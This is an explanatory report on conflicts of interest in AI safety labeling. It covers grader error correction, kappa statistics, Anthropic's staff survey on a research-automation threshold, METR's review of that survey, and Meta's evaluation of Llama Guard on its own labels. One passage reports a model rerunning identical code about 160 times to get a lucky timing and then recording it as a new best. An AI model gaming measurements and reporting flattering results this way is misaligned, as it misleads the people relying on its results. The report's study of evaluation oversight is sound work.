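# Conflicts of interest when AI developers' employees label safety evaluation data

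## How safety labels are made and what counts as a conflict of interest

Companies that build AI chatbots publish figures for how often their models behave safely. Each figure is based on safety labels, which are recorded judgments that a reply is harmful or harmless, or that a model can or cannot do something dangerous. People make all of these judgments, or enough of them to set up software that makes the rest. Some of these labelers (also called annotators or raters) work for the company whose model they judge, and others depend on it for fees or contracts. That dependence creates a conflict of interest, which matters because changes in the labels change the published figure.

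### From a written rule to a published rate

In a hypothetical case, a user tells a chatbot that a neighbor has locked a borrowed drill in a shed, and asks how to open the padlock. The chatbot declines to help with a break-in, but then explains how a padlock's pins work and which cheap padlocks open most easily.

Before anyone can label this reply safe or unsafe, people must decide to include theft in the test and write labeling guidelines, the rules for what counts as unsafe. Suppose the guidelines forbid "practical help with theft or trespass". Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) argue in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* that evaluation "is never neutral", because people must choose what to evaluate, how to measure it and which result counts as good.

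Writing the test prompts also involves choices. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) describes a platform that turns a written safety policy into adversarial prompts and scores the replies with an AI rater, which the company behind the platform had checked against human judgments. At Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, staff policy experts do part of this work by hand. For tests of long conversations, they specify a simulated user's persona, aims and tactics, and a Claude model then writes that user's messages. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, built the main test set in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

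Two labelers read the padlock reply. One marks it safe because the chatbot refused, while the other marks it unsafe because a list of weak padlocks is practical help even after a refusal. A third person resolves the disagreement under a fixed procedure, which researchers call adjudication, and chooses "unsafe". That becomes the gold label, which everyone who later uses the data treats as correct.

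Gold labels are expensive, so evaluators collect few of them and use an automated grader, a language model instructed to label replies, for the rest. In a typical setup, such as the one in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), a small set of replies has both an expert's label and the grader's, and a far larger set has only the grader's. Someone picks the grader and writes its instructions, which do not always work. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) tested nine language models on five collections of online text, each with its own definition of toxic, hateful or offensive language. Better prompts corrected only 34.8% of the labels that the models had initially got wrong. The models did better when their own explanation of the concept was close to the definition they were supposed to apply.

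A grader's mistakes distort the final rate in a predictable way. Let f be the true share of unsafe replies, c the share of unsafe replies that the grader catches, and w the share of safe replies that it wrongly flags. The failure rate it reports will then be, on average,

r = c × f + w × (1 − f).

Suppose 40 of 1,000 replies are unsafe, and the grader catches 80% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. It flags 32 replies correctly and 48 incorrectly, so the reported failure rate is 8% when the true rate is 4%. The incorrect flags outnumber the correct ones because there are far more safe replies than unsafe ones.

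Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend correcting the distortion with a formula from 1978. Rewritten for failure rates, it is f = (r − w) / (c − w), which in the example gives (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 4% again. An evaluator finds c and w by comparing the grader's labels with human labels on a calibration set. This set can be small. In one of their worked cases, with a very large test set, about 200 human-labeled examples narrow the range of uncertainty to less than ten percentage points.

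The whole result then depends on those 200 labels. Lee and colleagues explicitly treat human evaluation as the truth and assume that labelers either agree or settle their disagreements by a set procedure. If the labelers are biased, the corrected result will be too. For example, if they mark half of the 40 unsafe replies (the borderline ones, like the padlock reply) as safe, a grader that matches them perfectly will report 2%, and the formula will make no correction. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) analyzes this case. A grader's measured accuracy is in fact its agreement with the human labeler. Evaluators can correct that figure only if they know the labeler's own error rates and the human and grader err independently of each other. That independence is doubtful when both follow one company's guidelines.

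Finally, the developer chooses what to publish. Anthropic released a safety document, called a system card, with Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. It reports that 94.67% of the model's replies to single harmful requests were harmless, across 16 policy areas and seven languages. With the instructions that the company adds on its consumer website, the figure is 99.53%. Both figures are accurate for their setups, but a reader who saw only one would get a different impression of the model than a reader who saw only the other. Much of the shortfall in the lower figure came from replies like the invented one. In one, the model declined to name a drug dose but then gave details on how to make an injection safer. Anthropic calls its grading "deliberately conservative", and counted many such replies as failures even though they discouraged drug use. A more lenient rule would have raised the score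 with no change in the model. Choosing the stricter rule seems to have gone against Anthropic's commercial interest, but the company still made that choice itself.

OpenAI counts a reply as safe if its own policies do not prohibit it. The company cautions against comparing scores across system cards because its policies, graders and datasets change.

### The people who label

Human judgments come from several groups, including the developer's own staff. At Anthropic, policy experts write test specifications, then read the resulting transcripts and describe how a new model compares with the last. Developers also pay outside experts, such as doctors, for judgments that need professional training.

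Contract and crowd workers do much of the routine labeling, usually through a vendor firm that recruits and manages them and sells their labels to developers. Anthropic uses such workers for safety evaluation, among other tasks. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, roughly 50,000 contractors had exchanges with the company's models, and outside vendors rather than Anthropic vetted these contractors. Only some of that work would have been safety labeling, but the number gives an idea of the contract workforce's size.

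The fourth kind of labeler belongs to a group that the harm would affect. For example, researchers have asked women journalists to label harassment aimed at women journalists, and have recruited feminist activists to label hate speech alongside crowd workers.

### Conflict of interest

Medicine has the most developed account of conflicts of interest. In 2009, a committee of the US Institute of Medicine defined a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence a professional's judgment about a primary one. The definition appears in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of a book about ties between doctors, researchers and the companies that sell medical products.

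A medical researcher's primary interest may be sound research or the welfare of patients, while a labeler's is an accurate label. Secondary interests include money, advancement, recognition and favors to friends or colleagues. The committee considered most of them legitimate, even desirable, within limits. They become objectionable when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision. Rules tend to focus on money. The committee thought this reasonable because money is easier to measure and regulate than ambition, but did not claim that money corrupts more.

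Under this definition, an employee who holds shares in an AI company and labels that company's model has a conflict of interest, even if the employee is honest and every label is right. People in this position often object that money would never sway them, or that others should judge the work and ignore their finances. The National Academies committee answered that outsiders can seldom establish a person's motives, and that a secondary interest can influence people without their knowing it. It added that many of the people a decision affects cannot check it, or can check it only after the damage is done, and that many decisions are close calls with respectable reasons on each side. This last point applies especially well to labeling. The padlock reply is a close call, and readers of the final percentage never see it.

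The committee also objected to sorting conflicts into "actual" and "perceived" ones. If a stake has distorted someone's judgment, the problem is misconduct of some kind rather than a conflict of interest. But the committee also wanted to prevent loose accusations, and held that charges should be limited to circumstances that a policy specifies in advance, based on experience.

Conflicts of interest vary in severity. The committee judges the likelihood of undue influence by how valuable the secondary interest is, how long and close the relationship is, and how much discretion the person has. It judges the harm that could follow by how valuable the primary interest is, how far the consequences reach, and whom the person answers to. A crowd worker who earns a small sum per item and follows detailed rules ranks low on most of these criteria. The worker's pay also rewards speed more than leniency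 toward the developer. A senior employee with equity who writes the guidelines ranks high, because one sentence in the guidelines can change thousands of labels. The employee's equity resembles the committee's own example of a strong financial interest, a stake in a small biotechnology company whose value depends on the result of a trial.

A severe conflict of interest need not disqualify someone. The National Academies committee would make an exception for a scientist who holds a patent on a product, letting them help develop it and design an early trial if its safe use requires their knowledge. AI developers can make the same argument for their own staff, who know the model and its test tools better than outsiders do. This is a fair argument, but it supports involving staff more than giving them the final say. Medicine and pollution auditing have better data than AI on how often a stake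 in the result changes people's judgments.

Three other things can affect a label, and people easily confuse them with a conflict of interest. One is positionality, the way a person's social position and experience shape what they notice and judge to be harmful. A labeler who has been burgled may read the padlock reply differently from one who has been locked out, and researchers have measured such differences between demographic groups. A company can remove a financial stake but not a person's background, so a wider mix of labelers makes more sense as a remedy than recusal. If every outlook counted as a conflict of interest, the term would cover everybody and financial stakes would be harder to identify.

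Bias from a conflict of interest differs from both ordinary error and loyalty to a written policy. A tired labeler who misreads transcripts will miss some harms and report others that aren't there, while a stake in the outcome should push mistakes mostly in one direction. As an example of loyalty to policy, suppose the guidelines permit any general information about locks. A labeler who thinks this rule is foolish but still marks such a reply safe has applied the rule faithfully, and pay has not influenced the label. If there is a conflict, it lies with whoever wrote the rule while having a stake in the score.

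### Why labelers disagree

Disagreement between labelers is the most visible sign that something other than the reply is affecting the labels. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) sorts the causes of disagreement into operational failures, ambiguous policy and differing values.

In an operational failure, the labeler misunderstands the task or does it badly. A common example is judging the user's request along with the chatbot's reply when the instructions ask only about the reply. A labeler who did this with the padlock exchange might mark the reply unsafe merely because the user wanted to get into a neighbor's shed. Better training and quality control should help. Ambiguity is a fault in the guidelines. For example, a ban on "offensive language" leaves unclear whether a teacher may quote some, and a clearer rule would fix this.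 Labelers who understand both the rule and the task may still disagree because their cultures, identities or values lead them to different views of harm. In those cases, Oesterling and colleagues call for deliberation about how to accommodate the different views.

Ambiguity and differing values overlap as causes of disagreement between labelers. One example is a principle that outputs should "encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". The wording is vague, but nobody can make it more precise without deciding whose idea of equality to adopt. A majority vote, the usual way of settling disagreements, hides these causes because it produces one label whether the minority was careless, confused by the wording or right about a harm that the others had never encountered.

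Labelers' explanations of their decisions can be unreliable because people often give reasons after the fact that played no part in the decision. Oesterling and colleagues instead fit a simple statistical model to each labeler's past labels to infer the rules that person actually uses. In tests on AI labelers, these models predicted labels with more than 80% accuracy.

Conflict of interest is not on their list, but it does not need a separate entry because a labeler's stake can act through the causes already named. A labeler with a quota may skim, and an employee whose team is waiting to launch may read an ambiguous rule generously. Someone who saw only the label could not distinguish the first from an innocent operational failure, or the second from an honest reading of a vague rule.

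How much disagreement an evaluator should tolerate depends on what the labels are for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of guidelines. Under prescriptive guidelines, every labeler must apply the same belief, so a disagreement means that a labeler made a mistake or the rule needs work. Under descriptive guidelines, labelers give their own views, and a disagreement may be the information that the researcher wants.

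In an experiment comparing labels based on personal opinion with labels based on detailed rules, 60 people were randomly assigned to three groups of 20. All of them labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The second applied detailed criteria for hate speech. The third was asked the same question as the second but given only a short definition. On average, two members of the group with detailed criteria agreed on 93.7% of posts, compared with 73.9% in the personal-opinion group and 72.5% in the short-definition group. Asking people to apply criteria evidently does little to increase agreement unless the criteria are spelled out, because people fall back on their own opinions.

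Developers' safety tests are mostly prescriptive, as OpenAI's reliance on its own policies illustrates. One advantage, as Röttger and colleagues point out, is that outsiders can see and challenge a written rule, provided that the company publishes it. But a prescriptive label records whether a reply broke the company's rule, and a reply may do harm without breaking it. Detailed guidelines also shift discretion, and any conflict of interest with it, from the labeler to whoever writes them.

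### Measuring agreement

Evaluators often report inter-rater agreement, the share of items to which labelers give the same label, as evidence that their labels are sound. For rare harms this percentage can mislead badly. Suppose two labelers each read the same 100 replies, with these results:

| | B marks unsafe | B marks safe |
|---|---|---|
| **A marks unsafe** | 4 | 4 |
| **A marks safe** | 4 | 88 |

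A and B agree on 92 of 100 replies, but on only 4 of the 12 that at least one of them marked unsafe. Nearly all of their agreement comes from the 88 easy cases, which neither marked unsafe.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how far two labelers exceed the agreement that chance would give. The formula is

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E),

where A is the agreement observed and E the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Each labeler here marks 8% of replies unsafe and 92% safe. If they scattered those labels at random, both would say "unsafe" with probability 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064 and both would say "safe" with probability 0.92 × 0.92 = 0.8464. So E is 0.8528, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.8528) / (1 − 0.8528), or about 0.46.

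Kappa is only 0.46 despite 92% raw agreement because unsafe replies are rare. If half the replies were unsafe, and the labelers agreed on 46 unsafe and 46 safe replies and split over the other 8 as before, raw agreement would still be 92% but kappa would be 0.84. If labeler B instead marked all 100 replies safe without reading them, raw agreement with A would again be 92%, but kappa would be zero.

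In the Twitter experiment, Röttger and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, a related statistic for larger groups of labelers. The 72.5% agreement in the group with the short definition corresponded to a kappa of 0.15, and the 93.7% agreement in the group with detailed rules to a kappa of 0.78.

Kappa measures how consistently labelers agree, and they can agree on wrong labels. If A and B work for the same developer and both wrongly mark the same 20 borderline replies as safe, kappa counts those replies as 20 agreements. Only a labeler without their conflict of interest, reading the same transcripts, could reveal the bias.

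## Anthropic staff judge whether a model has reached a danger threshold

Some safety labels apply to a whole model rather than to a single reply. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it had to decide whether the model could do the work of a junior AI researcher, an ability the company treats as a danger sign. Anthropic could no longer settle the question with automated tests, so it relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees. An outside evaluator later examined how the company gathered and summarized those opinions, so the public record is unusually full.

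### How 16 opinions decided the question

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules linking what a model can do to the safeguards it needs. The version that applied to Opus 4.6 had a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model crossed if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". The worry is that a model that can do AI research could speed up AI development so much that Anthropic could not assess and reduce the risks in time.

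For earlier models, Anthropic had relied on a set of programming and research tasks that a model would have to pass before it could plausibly replace a researcher. A model that passed might still be unable to manage weeks of loosely defined work. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, the model passed most of the tasks. One was to make a piece of low-level code run faster, and Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 40 hours to reach a 300-fold speedup. Opus 4.6 reached 190-fold with the company's standard scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and organizes its work) and 427-fold with an experimental one. It scored 0.612 on another set of research tasks, where only a score below 0.6 would have ruled out the ability to replace a researcher.

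Anthropic therefore asked 16 technical staff whether, with three months of improvements to scaffolding and tools, the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven answered that this was unlikely, three that it was likely, and two that the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five people whose answers implied higher risk. By its account, each of them had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or, on reflection, judged the model less capable. The company concluded that none of the 16 believed the model could become such a replacement within three months. In its February 2026 Risk Report, a wider assessment of the dangers posed by its models, Anthropic likewise stated that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

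Anthropic had set no cutoff in advance, but said it would broadly expect a model over the threshold to receive many yes answers, from most or all of its research areas. Five yes answers out of 16 might have fallen short of that, and the company could have argued so from the original answers, which it published in the system card. It also called the case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model". One internal team wrote up the evidence and another criticized it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then made the decision.

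### METR's objections

In May 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, published two versions of its review of the Risk Report's argument. The original assessed the report as it stood in April, and the update took account of corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. METR rated each problem it found as minor, significant or critical. It rated none as critical, but concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to support the claim of very low risk.

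Several of METR's objections concern how Anthropic worded the question. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes a questionnaire titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's name for its tiers of safeguards, and the opening line told staff that the survey was one of the main inputs on ruling ASL-4 in or out. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR saw nothing improper in stating the survey's purpose, but thought that this wording could lead employees to understate what the model could do, a problem it rated as minor. The wording was still the opposite of blinding, the practice of hiding facts that could sway labelers, because staff knew what their answers were for and which answer their employer expected.

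METR considered the answer options a more serious fault. The lowest one was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% had to choose the same answer. If all 16 had privately believed there was a 40% chance of crossing a danger threshold within three months, which would hardly count as very low risk, Anthropic could have reported the same unanimous result. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

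METR also doubted that employees could answer accurately even with finer options. Its earlier randomized trials on how AI affects programmers' productivity had left it skeptical that people can judge AI's effect on their own work. It was especially skeptical of respondents' forecasts of what a model they had barely used could do with better scaffolding. Even an honest employee with no shares and no fear of the boss could make these mistakes.

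METR considered the small sample a minor issue. Sixteen answers can rule out little. If 17% of all technical staff thought the model could replace a junior researcher, 16 people picked at random would still all disagree about one time in 20 (0.83^16 ≈ 0.05). Anthropic also did not pick its respondents at random. Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users, and this time it included people from general research channels and maintenance roles. Anthropic reasoned that heavy users might do work that is unusually easy to automate, but acknowledged that people need experience with a model to have an informed opinion of it. The new group reported smaller productivity gains than the heavy users had. Both ways of choosing respondents are defensible, but whoever makes the choice can shift the result.

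The follow-up with five employees worried METR because people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than on a form. METR also rated this problem as minor. It had no reason to think anyone had pressed the employees hard, though it had seen only Anthropic's summaries of the exchanges.

METR's original review also found a plain error in the reported result. One of the five never directly answered that the chance was below 50%. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a no. METR classed this as a significant issue and wrote that an accurate summary would have been that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer. Anthropic may well have understood the respondent correctly, but it in effect supplied a label on that person's behalf, which made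 the result unanimous.

A smaller discrepancy also made the survey results look more reassuring. The questionnaire asked about "modest" improvements in scaffolding, but Anthropic left that word out of the Risk Report. An employee who doubts that modest improvements would be enough may still think that large ones would be, and some respondents did believe that sufficiently powerful scaffolding would enable Opus 4.6 to do the job. METR removed both complaints from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

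Finally, METR questioned whether replacing a researcher was the right test. AI could run every experiment and analyze the results while humans still set the direction. Research would then not be fully automated, but AI development could still speed up enormously. Even an honest, well-designed staff survey about replacement would have missed this danger.

Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied substantially on evidence from outside the Risk Report, including its own tests of the model. It also noted that the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of science. METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion without such evidence. Anthropic could not have had the evidence from public use before the release. The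 staff were apparently right about the model, but that does not show that their survey was a reliable method.

### Would contacting all 16 have changed the result?

Anthropic had a good reason to go back to some respondents, because several of the five had given answers that seemed inconsistent with each other. For example, some thought the model could do an entry-level researcher's job but was unlikely to manage a week-long task even with human help. Others reported that it had made them only slightly more productive.

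But Anthropic wrote that "several" of the five had given surprising answers, and that it contacted all five. It therefore seems to have contacted at least some of them only because of their answer to the main question. The company reported no similar check on the 11 who had answered "unlikely". Productivity estimates in the survey ranged from 30% to 700%, and several respondents thought that the model had enough "raw power" for a junior researcher's work. Someone who reported a very large gain and still answered "unlikely" would have been as good a candidate for a clarifying question as someone who reported a very small gain and answered "likely". Anthropic has not reported whether any of the 11 gave that combination of answers.

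An invented example shows how the choice of whom to contact affects the count. Suppose 4 of 16 employees believe the model could replace a researcher and 12 do not, and a quarter of each group misreads the question and picks the wrong answer. Three believers and 3 doubters then answer "likely", for a total of 6. Contacting all 16 would correct every mistake and give the true count of 4. Contacting only the 6 would remove the 3 mistaken doubters but miss the believer who answered "unlikely", giving a count of 3.

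In this example, contacting only the 6 gives a better answer than contacting nobody. When few people hold a view, mistakes by the majority can easily outnumber mistakes by the minority, just as an automated grader's false alarms can outnumber its correct flags when unsafe replies are rare. Anthropic's decision to check the higher-risk answers was therefore reasonable, but checking only those answers cannot raise their number.

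Contacting all 16 respondents might have confirmed the company's conclusion. One of the mistakes Anthropic described, forecasting an easier threshold, would produce too many "likely" answers and few mistaken "unlikely" ones. But if the question was confusing enough for up to five out of five people to misjudge it, it would be surprising if the other 11 had all understood it. If each of them had a 10% chance of having misread it, the chance that at least one did would be about 69%. Contacting everyone would also have avoided revealing which answer had caused concern. An employee who learns that only "likely" answers bring a direct message may answer differently next time.

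### Which way staff interests push

Technology companies commonly pay technical staff partly in shares, so those employees gain when the company's value rises. A finding that a new model has crossed a danger threshold could lower that value by delaying a release or frightening customers. Anthropic did not report what shares, if any, the 16 respondents held, so outsiders cannot tell how much money any of them had at stake.

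The release schedule could put pressure on staff even if they owned no shares. In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic wrote that staff used the model itself to debug the tests and analyze their results "under time pressure". Employees who want to release a model they worked on, or don't want to delay their colleagues, have a reason to hope for a reassuring result.

For Opus 4.6, however, a higher-risk finding would have placed few new requirements on the company. Crossing the AI R&D-4 threshold required a level of security that Anthropic already had and a written case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. The company had already promised to write such a report for every model more capable than Opus 4.5, to avoid depending on difficult judgments about this threshold. A respondent who knew the policy well would have seen no obvious reason why a "likely"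 answer should stop the release. This weakens the suspicion that equity explains the result, though a lower-risk finding was still useful to the company's reputation.

Other interests favor the opposite answer. Many people work on AI safety because they fear what advanced models could do, and they may prefer a false alarm to a missed danger. Engineers may overrate a model they are proud of. Employees with equity could also gain if the model can do researchers' work, since investors might pay more for a company with such a valuable product. But respondents may have disliked the suggestion that software could do their junior colleagues' jobs, which would have pushed them toward answering "unlikely".

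The survey offers a little evidence that staff do not simply defer to their employer. Nearly a third of the respondents gave a higher-risk answer even though the questionnaire told them which capabilities the company did not expect to see. Informal polls on Anthropic's internal Slack in October 2026 suggest that staff can also err on the high side. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that employees voting with emoji said the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR, which treated the polls as very loose evidence, estimated that the company as a whole was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The two figures measure different things, because a person can work much faster and still wait weeks for a training run, but they give little sign that staff habitually play down what AI can do.

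To measure the effect of employment directly, a researcher would have to give the same model and question to comparable researchers with no stake in Anthropic. Neither Anthropic nor METR reported such a comparison, so the survey cannot show the size or even the direction of any bias from working there.

The respondents had a milder conflict of interest, by the National Academies committee's criteria, than the people who used their answers. Each respondent gave one of the 16 answers and chose from only a few options. The people who wrote the question, decided whom to contact again and summarized the result had far more discretion, and the executives who made the final decision had the most.

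The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Sam McCandlish, whom Brinsa names as the Responsible Scaling Officer in November 2026, are two of Anthropic's seven co-founders. In the fall of 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (Fortune, 2026) reports that each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The pledge reduces the founders' personal gain from a favorable decision, but they keep the other 20% and may care a good deal about how much they can give away. They also keep their voting power, because a single share that they hold through a joint company carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters.

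A separate trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board, and its trustees may not directly own company stock. This rule removes an obvious financial interest from the people who choose most of the directors, but it does not cover the staff who judge the models.

### A second survey and a higher threshold

Anthropic repeated the exercise two months later for Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that it offered to a limited group of partners because of its skill at hacking. This time 18 employees took part. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, dated April 7, gives their answers without any follow-up:

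| | Opus 4.6, original answers | Opus 4.6, after follow-up | Mythos Preview, no follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Already a drop-in replacement** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Could become one within three months** | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| **Unlikely, or no such view reported** | 11 | 15 | 13 |
| **Never directly answered** | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The four respondents in the last column put the chance at 50%, so their answers may not mean quite the same thing as the three "likely" answers in February.

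Anthropic had published the original answers in February too, but in April it let them stand as the result. It said it suspected that a dialogue to clarify the answers would lower the numbers, as one had for Opus 4.6 in February. That time, Anthropic had contacted only people who gave higher-risk answers, so the numbers could not have gone up, and the drop is poor evidence of what an even-handed follow-up would have found in April. METR had sent Anthropic a draft list of its objections on March 25, two weeks before the new system card. Anthropic did not explain why it skipped the dialogue for the new model.

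The results also cast doubt on how much these surveys can detect. By Anthropic's account, Mythos Preview was a much stronger model than Opus 4.6. On the code-speedup task, it reached 399-fold with the standard scaffold, compared with 190-fold for Opus 4.6. Yet 5 of 18 employees (28%) gave a higher-risk answer about Mythos Preview before any follow-up, compared with 5 of 16 (31%) for Opus 4.6. Perhaps better performance on tests did not make the model a better researcher. The surveys could also have missed a real change in staff opinion, because they had so few respondents, who may not have been the same people each time.

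By then the survey no longer matched the threshold, because Anthropic had replaced its policy in February. Under the new version, a model crosses the threshold if it could substitute for all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if it could dramatically speed up AI progress through automation, for example by doubling its pace. The second criterion covers the danger that METR thought the question about replacement had missed. The first is much harder to meet than the old standard of replacing one entry-level researcher. Even a unanimous yes on the old question would not have shown that Mythos Preview had crossed the new threshold. Anthropic both writes the policy and applies it, so it has discretion over what counts as dangerous as well as whether a model meets that definition.

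The survey became supporting evidence, and Anthropic relied more on the judgment of one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer. The main reason Anthropic gave for its decision was that staff had used Mythos Preview extensively and it did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially the senior ones. The company said the officer based this qualitative judgment on conversations with employees and observation of their work, and admitted that the basis for such a judgment is hard to make clear to others.

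Anthropic published examples of the model's failures so that outsiders would have something to examine. In one, a user asked Mythos Preview to make some code run faster. After improving the code, the model ran about 160 more experiments, many of them repeats of identical code to get a lucky measurement, and then recorded an unusually fast result as a new best. A competent researcher would not do this. But Anthropic chose the examples, and Claude helped find and summarize them, so outsiders cannot use them to tell how often the model fails or does excellent work.

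Anthropic also began to track its rate of progress with an index that combines scores from hundreds of tests. Mythos Preview's gains on the index were above the previous trend, which could have been a sign that AI was speeding up research. Anthropic attributed the gains to other causes and decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model.

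### From staff opinions to the pace of research

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic's test had changed from whether a model could do a person's job to how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes the policy that took effect in July. Anthropic would meet the threshold if it observed or expected progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, provided that AI was a plausible cause. Someone must still choose the baseline period, the measure of progress and how much of the progress to attribute to AI, even though a numerical threshold looks more objective than a staff survey.

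The August 2026 Risk Report showed how much could depend on those choices. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast. Anthropic was less definite in a private version that METR read. Brinsa reports that the company's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but that it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

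The threshold lay between 1.97 and 2, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. Anthropic's public statement may have been an honest account of its best guess, but it was also the more reassuring of two reasonable descriptions, as the unanimous summary of the February survey had been. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on November 5, 2026, that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which it described as an early warning.

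METR published a broader investigation on the same day, based on Anthropic's training metrics and test scores for unreleased models and on interviews with staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the main finding, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though Anthropic's staff had not agreed on how much AI contributed.

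This was a major change in method from the February survey, because people outside the company drew the conclusions and could compare what employees told them with internal data. The conclusions still depended on judgment, and the METR team was not unanimous. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public has to take much of the assessment on trust. Anthropic said the redacted details could help other developers move faster, which is a plausible reason and also a commercial one.

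In early November, Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity and had not taken part in the investigation, argued on November 6 that the company already appeared to have met it. On November 10, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The July policy counted expected as well as observed acceleration, so Anthropic could declare the threshold met without saying that any existing model had crossed it.

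METR's findings, published five days earlier, and the kind of document Anthropic was writing may both have influenced the change. Anthropic made the November statement in a securities filing, and a company that plays down a known risk in such a filing can face lawsuits from investors. Anthropic therefore had a legal reason to say that it had reached the threshold, one it did not have in February, when it summarized a staff survey. It also had a commercial reason, because investors may welcome the news that AI is speeding up a company's research.

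## Company employees as routine labelers at Meta, NVIDIA and xAI

Anthropic's survey of 16 employees was unusual. Employees more often label thousands of individual prompts and replies, and companies use the labels to train and test safety filters. These filters are models that mark each user prompt and chatbot reply as safe or unsafe. Evaluators also use them as automated graders, so bias in one company's labels can affect safety results for models its staff never saw.

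### Meta's test of its own filter

Meta released a filter called Llama Guard in December 2023. According to *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the company took opening user messages from conversations that Anthropic had published and had an internal Llama model write new replies, some cooperative and some refusals. Meta's in-house red team, whose job is to provoke models into bad behavior, then labeled 13,997 prompts with their replies. They marked each prompt and each reply safe or unsafe and assigned it to a category, such as criminal planning or self-harm. Meta trained the filter on a random three-quarters of the data and tested it on the rest, about 3,500 pairs.

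Because the same team labeled both parts, the filter could learn the team's habits from the first part and get credit for them on the second. Inan and colleagues also used two test sets that other people had labeled. One came from OpenAI, and the other, ToxicChat, came from university researchers. They compared Llama Guard with OpenAI's moderation tool and with Perspective, Google's filter for online comments:

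| | Meta's test set, prompts | Meta's test set, replies | OpenAI's test set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama Guard** | 0.945 | 0.953 | 0.847 | 0.626 |
| **OpenAI's tool** | 0.764 | 0.769 | 0.856 | 0.588 |
| **Perspective** | 0.728 | 0.699 | 0.787 | 0.532 |

The table scores each filter by the area under its precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged items that the labelers had marked unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe items that the filter flags. A more sensitive setting usually raises recall and lowers precision, and the score summarizes that trade-off across all settings. A perfect filter scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores roughly the share of unsafe items in the test set (about 0.48 for Meta's prompts). That share varies between test sets, so it makes more sense to compare filters within a column than across columns.

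Each company's filter did best, relative to the other's, on its own company's labels. Meta's filter, Llama Guard, led OpenAI's by 0.18 on Meta's labels but by only 0.04 on ToxicChat, and trailed by 0.01 on OpenAI's labels.

Labeling that favored Llama Guard could produce this pattern. If the red team tended to overlook some kinds of harm, Llama Guard would have learned from its labels to overlook them too, and a rival that correctly flagged them would have lost points. The team could not have graded Llama Guard's answers leniently, because Meta had to collect the labels before it could train the filter on them.

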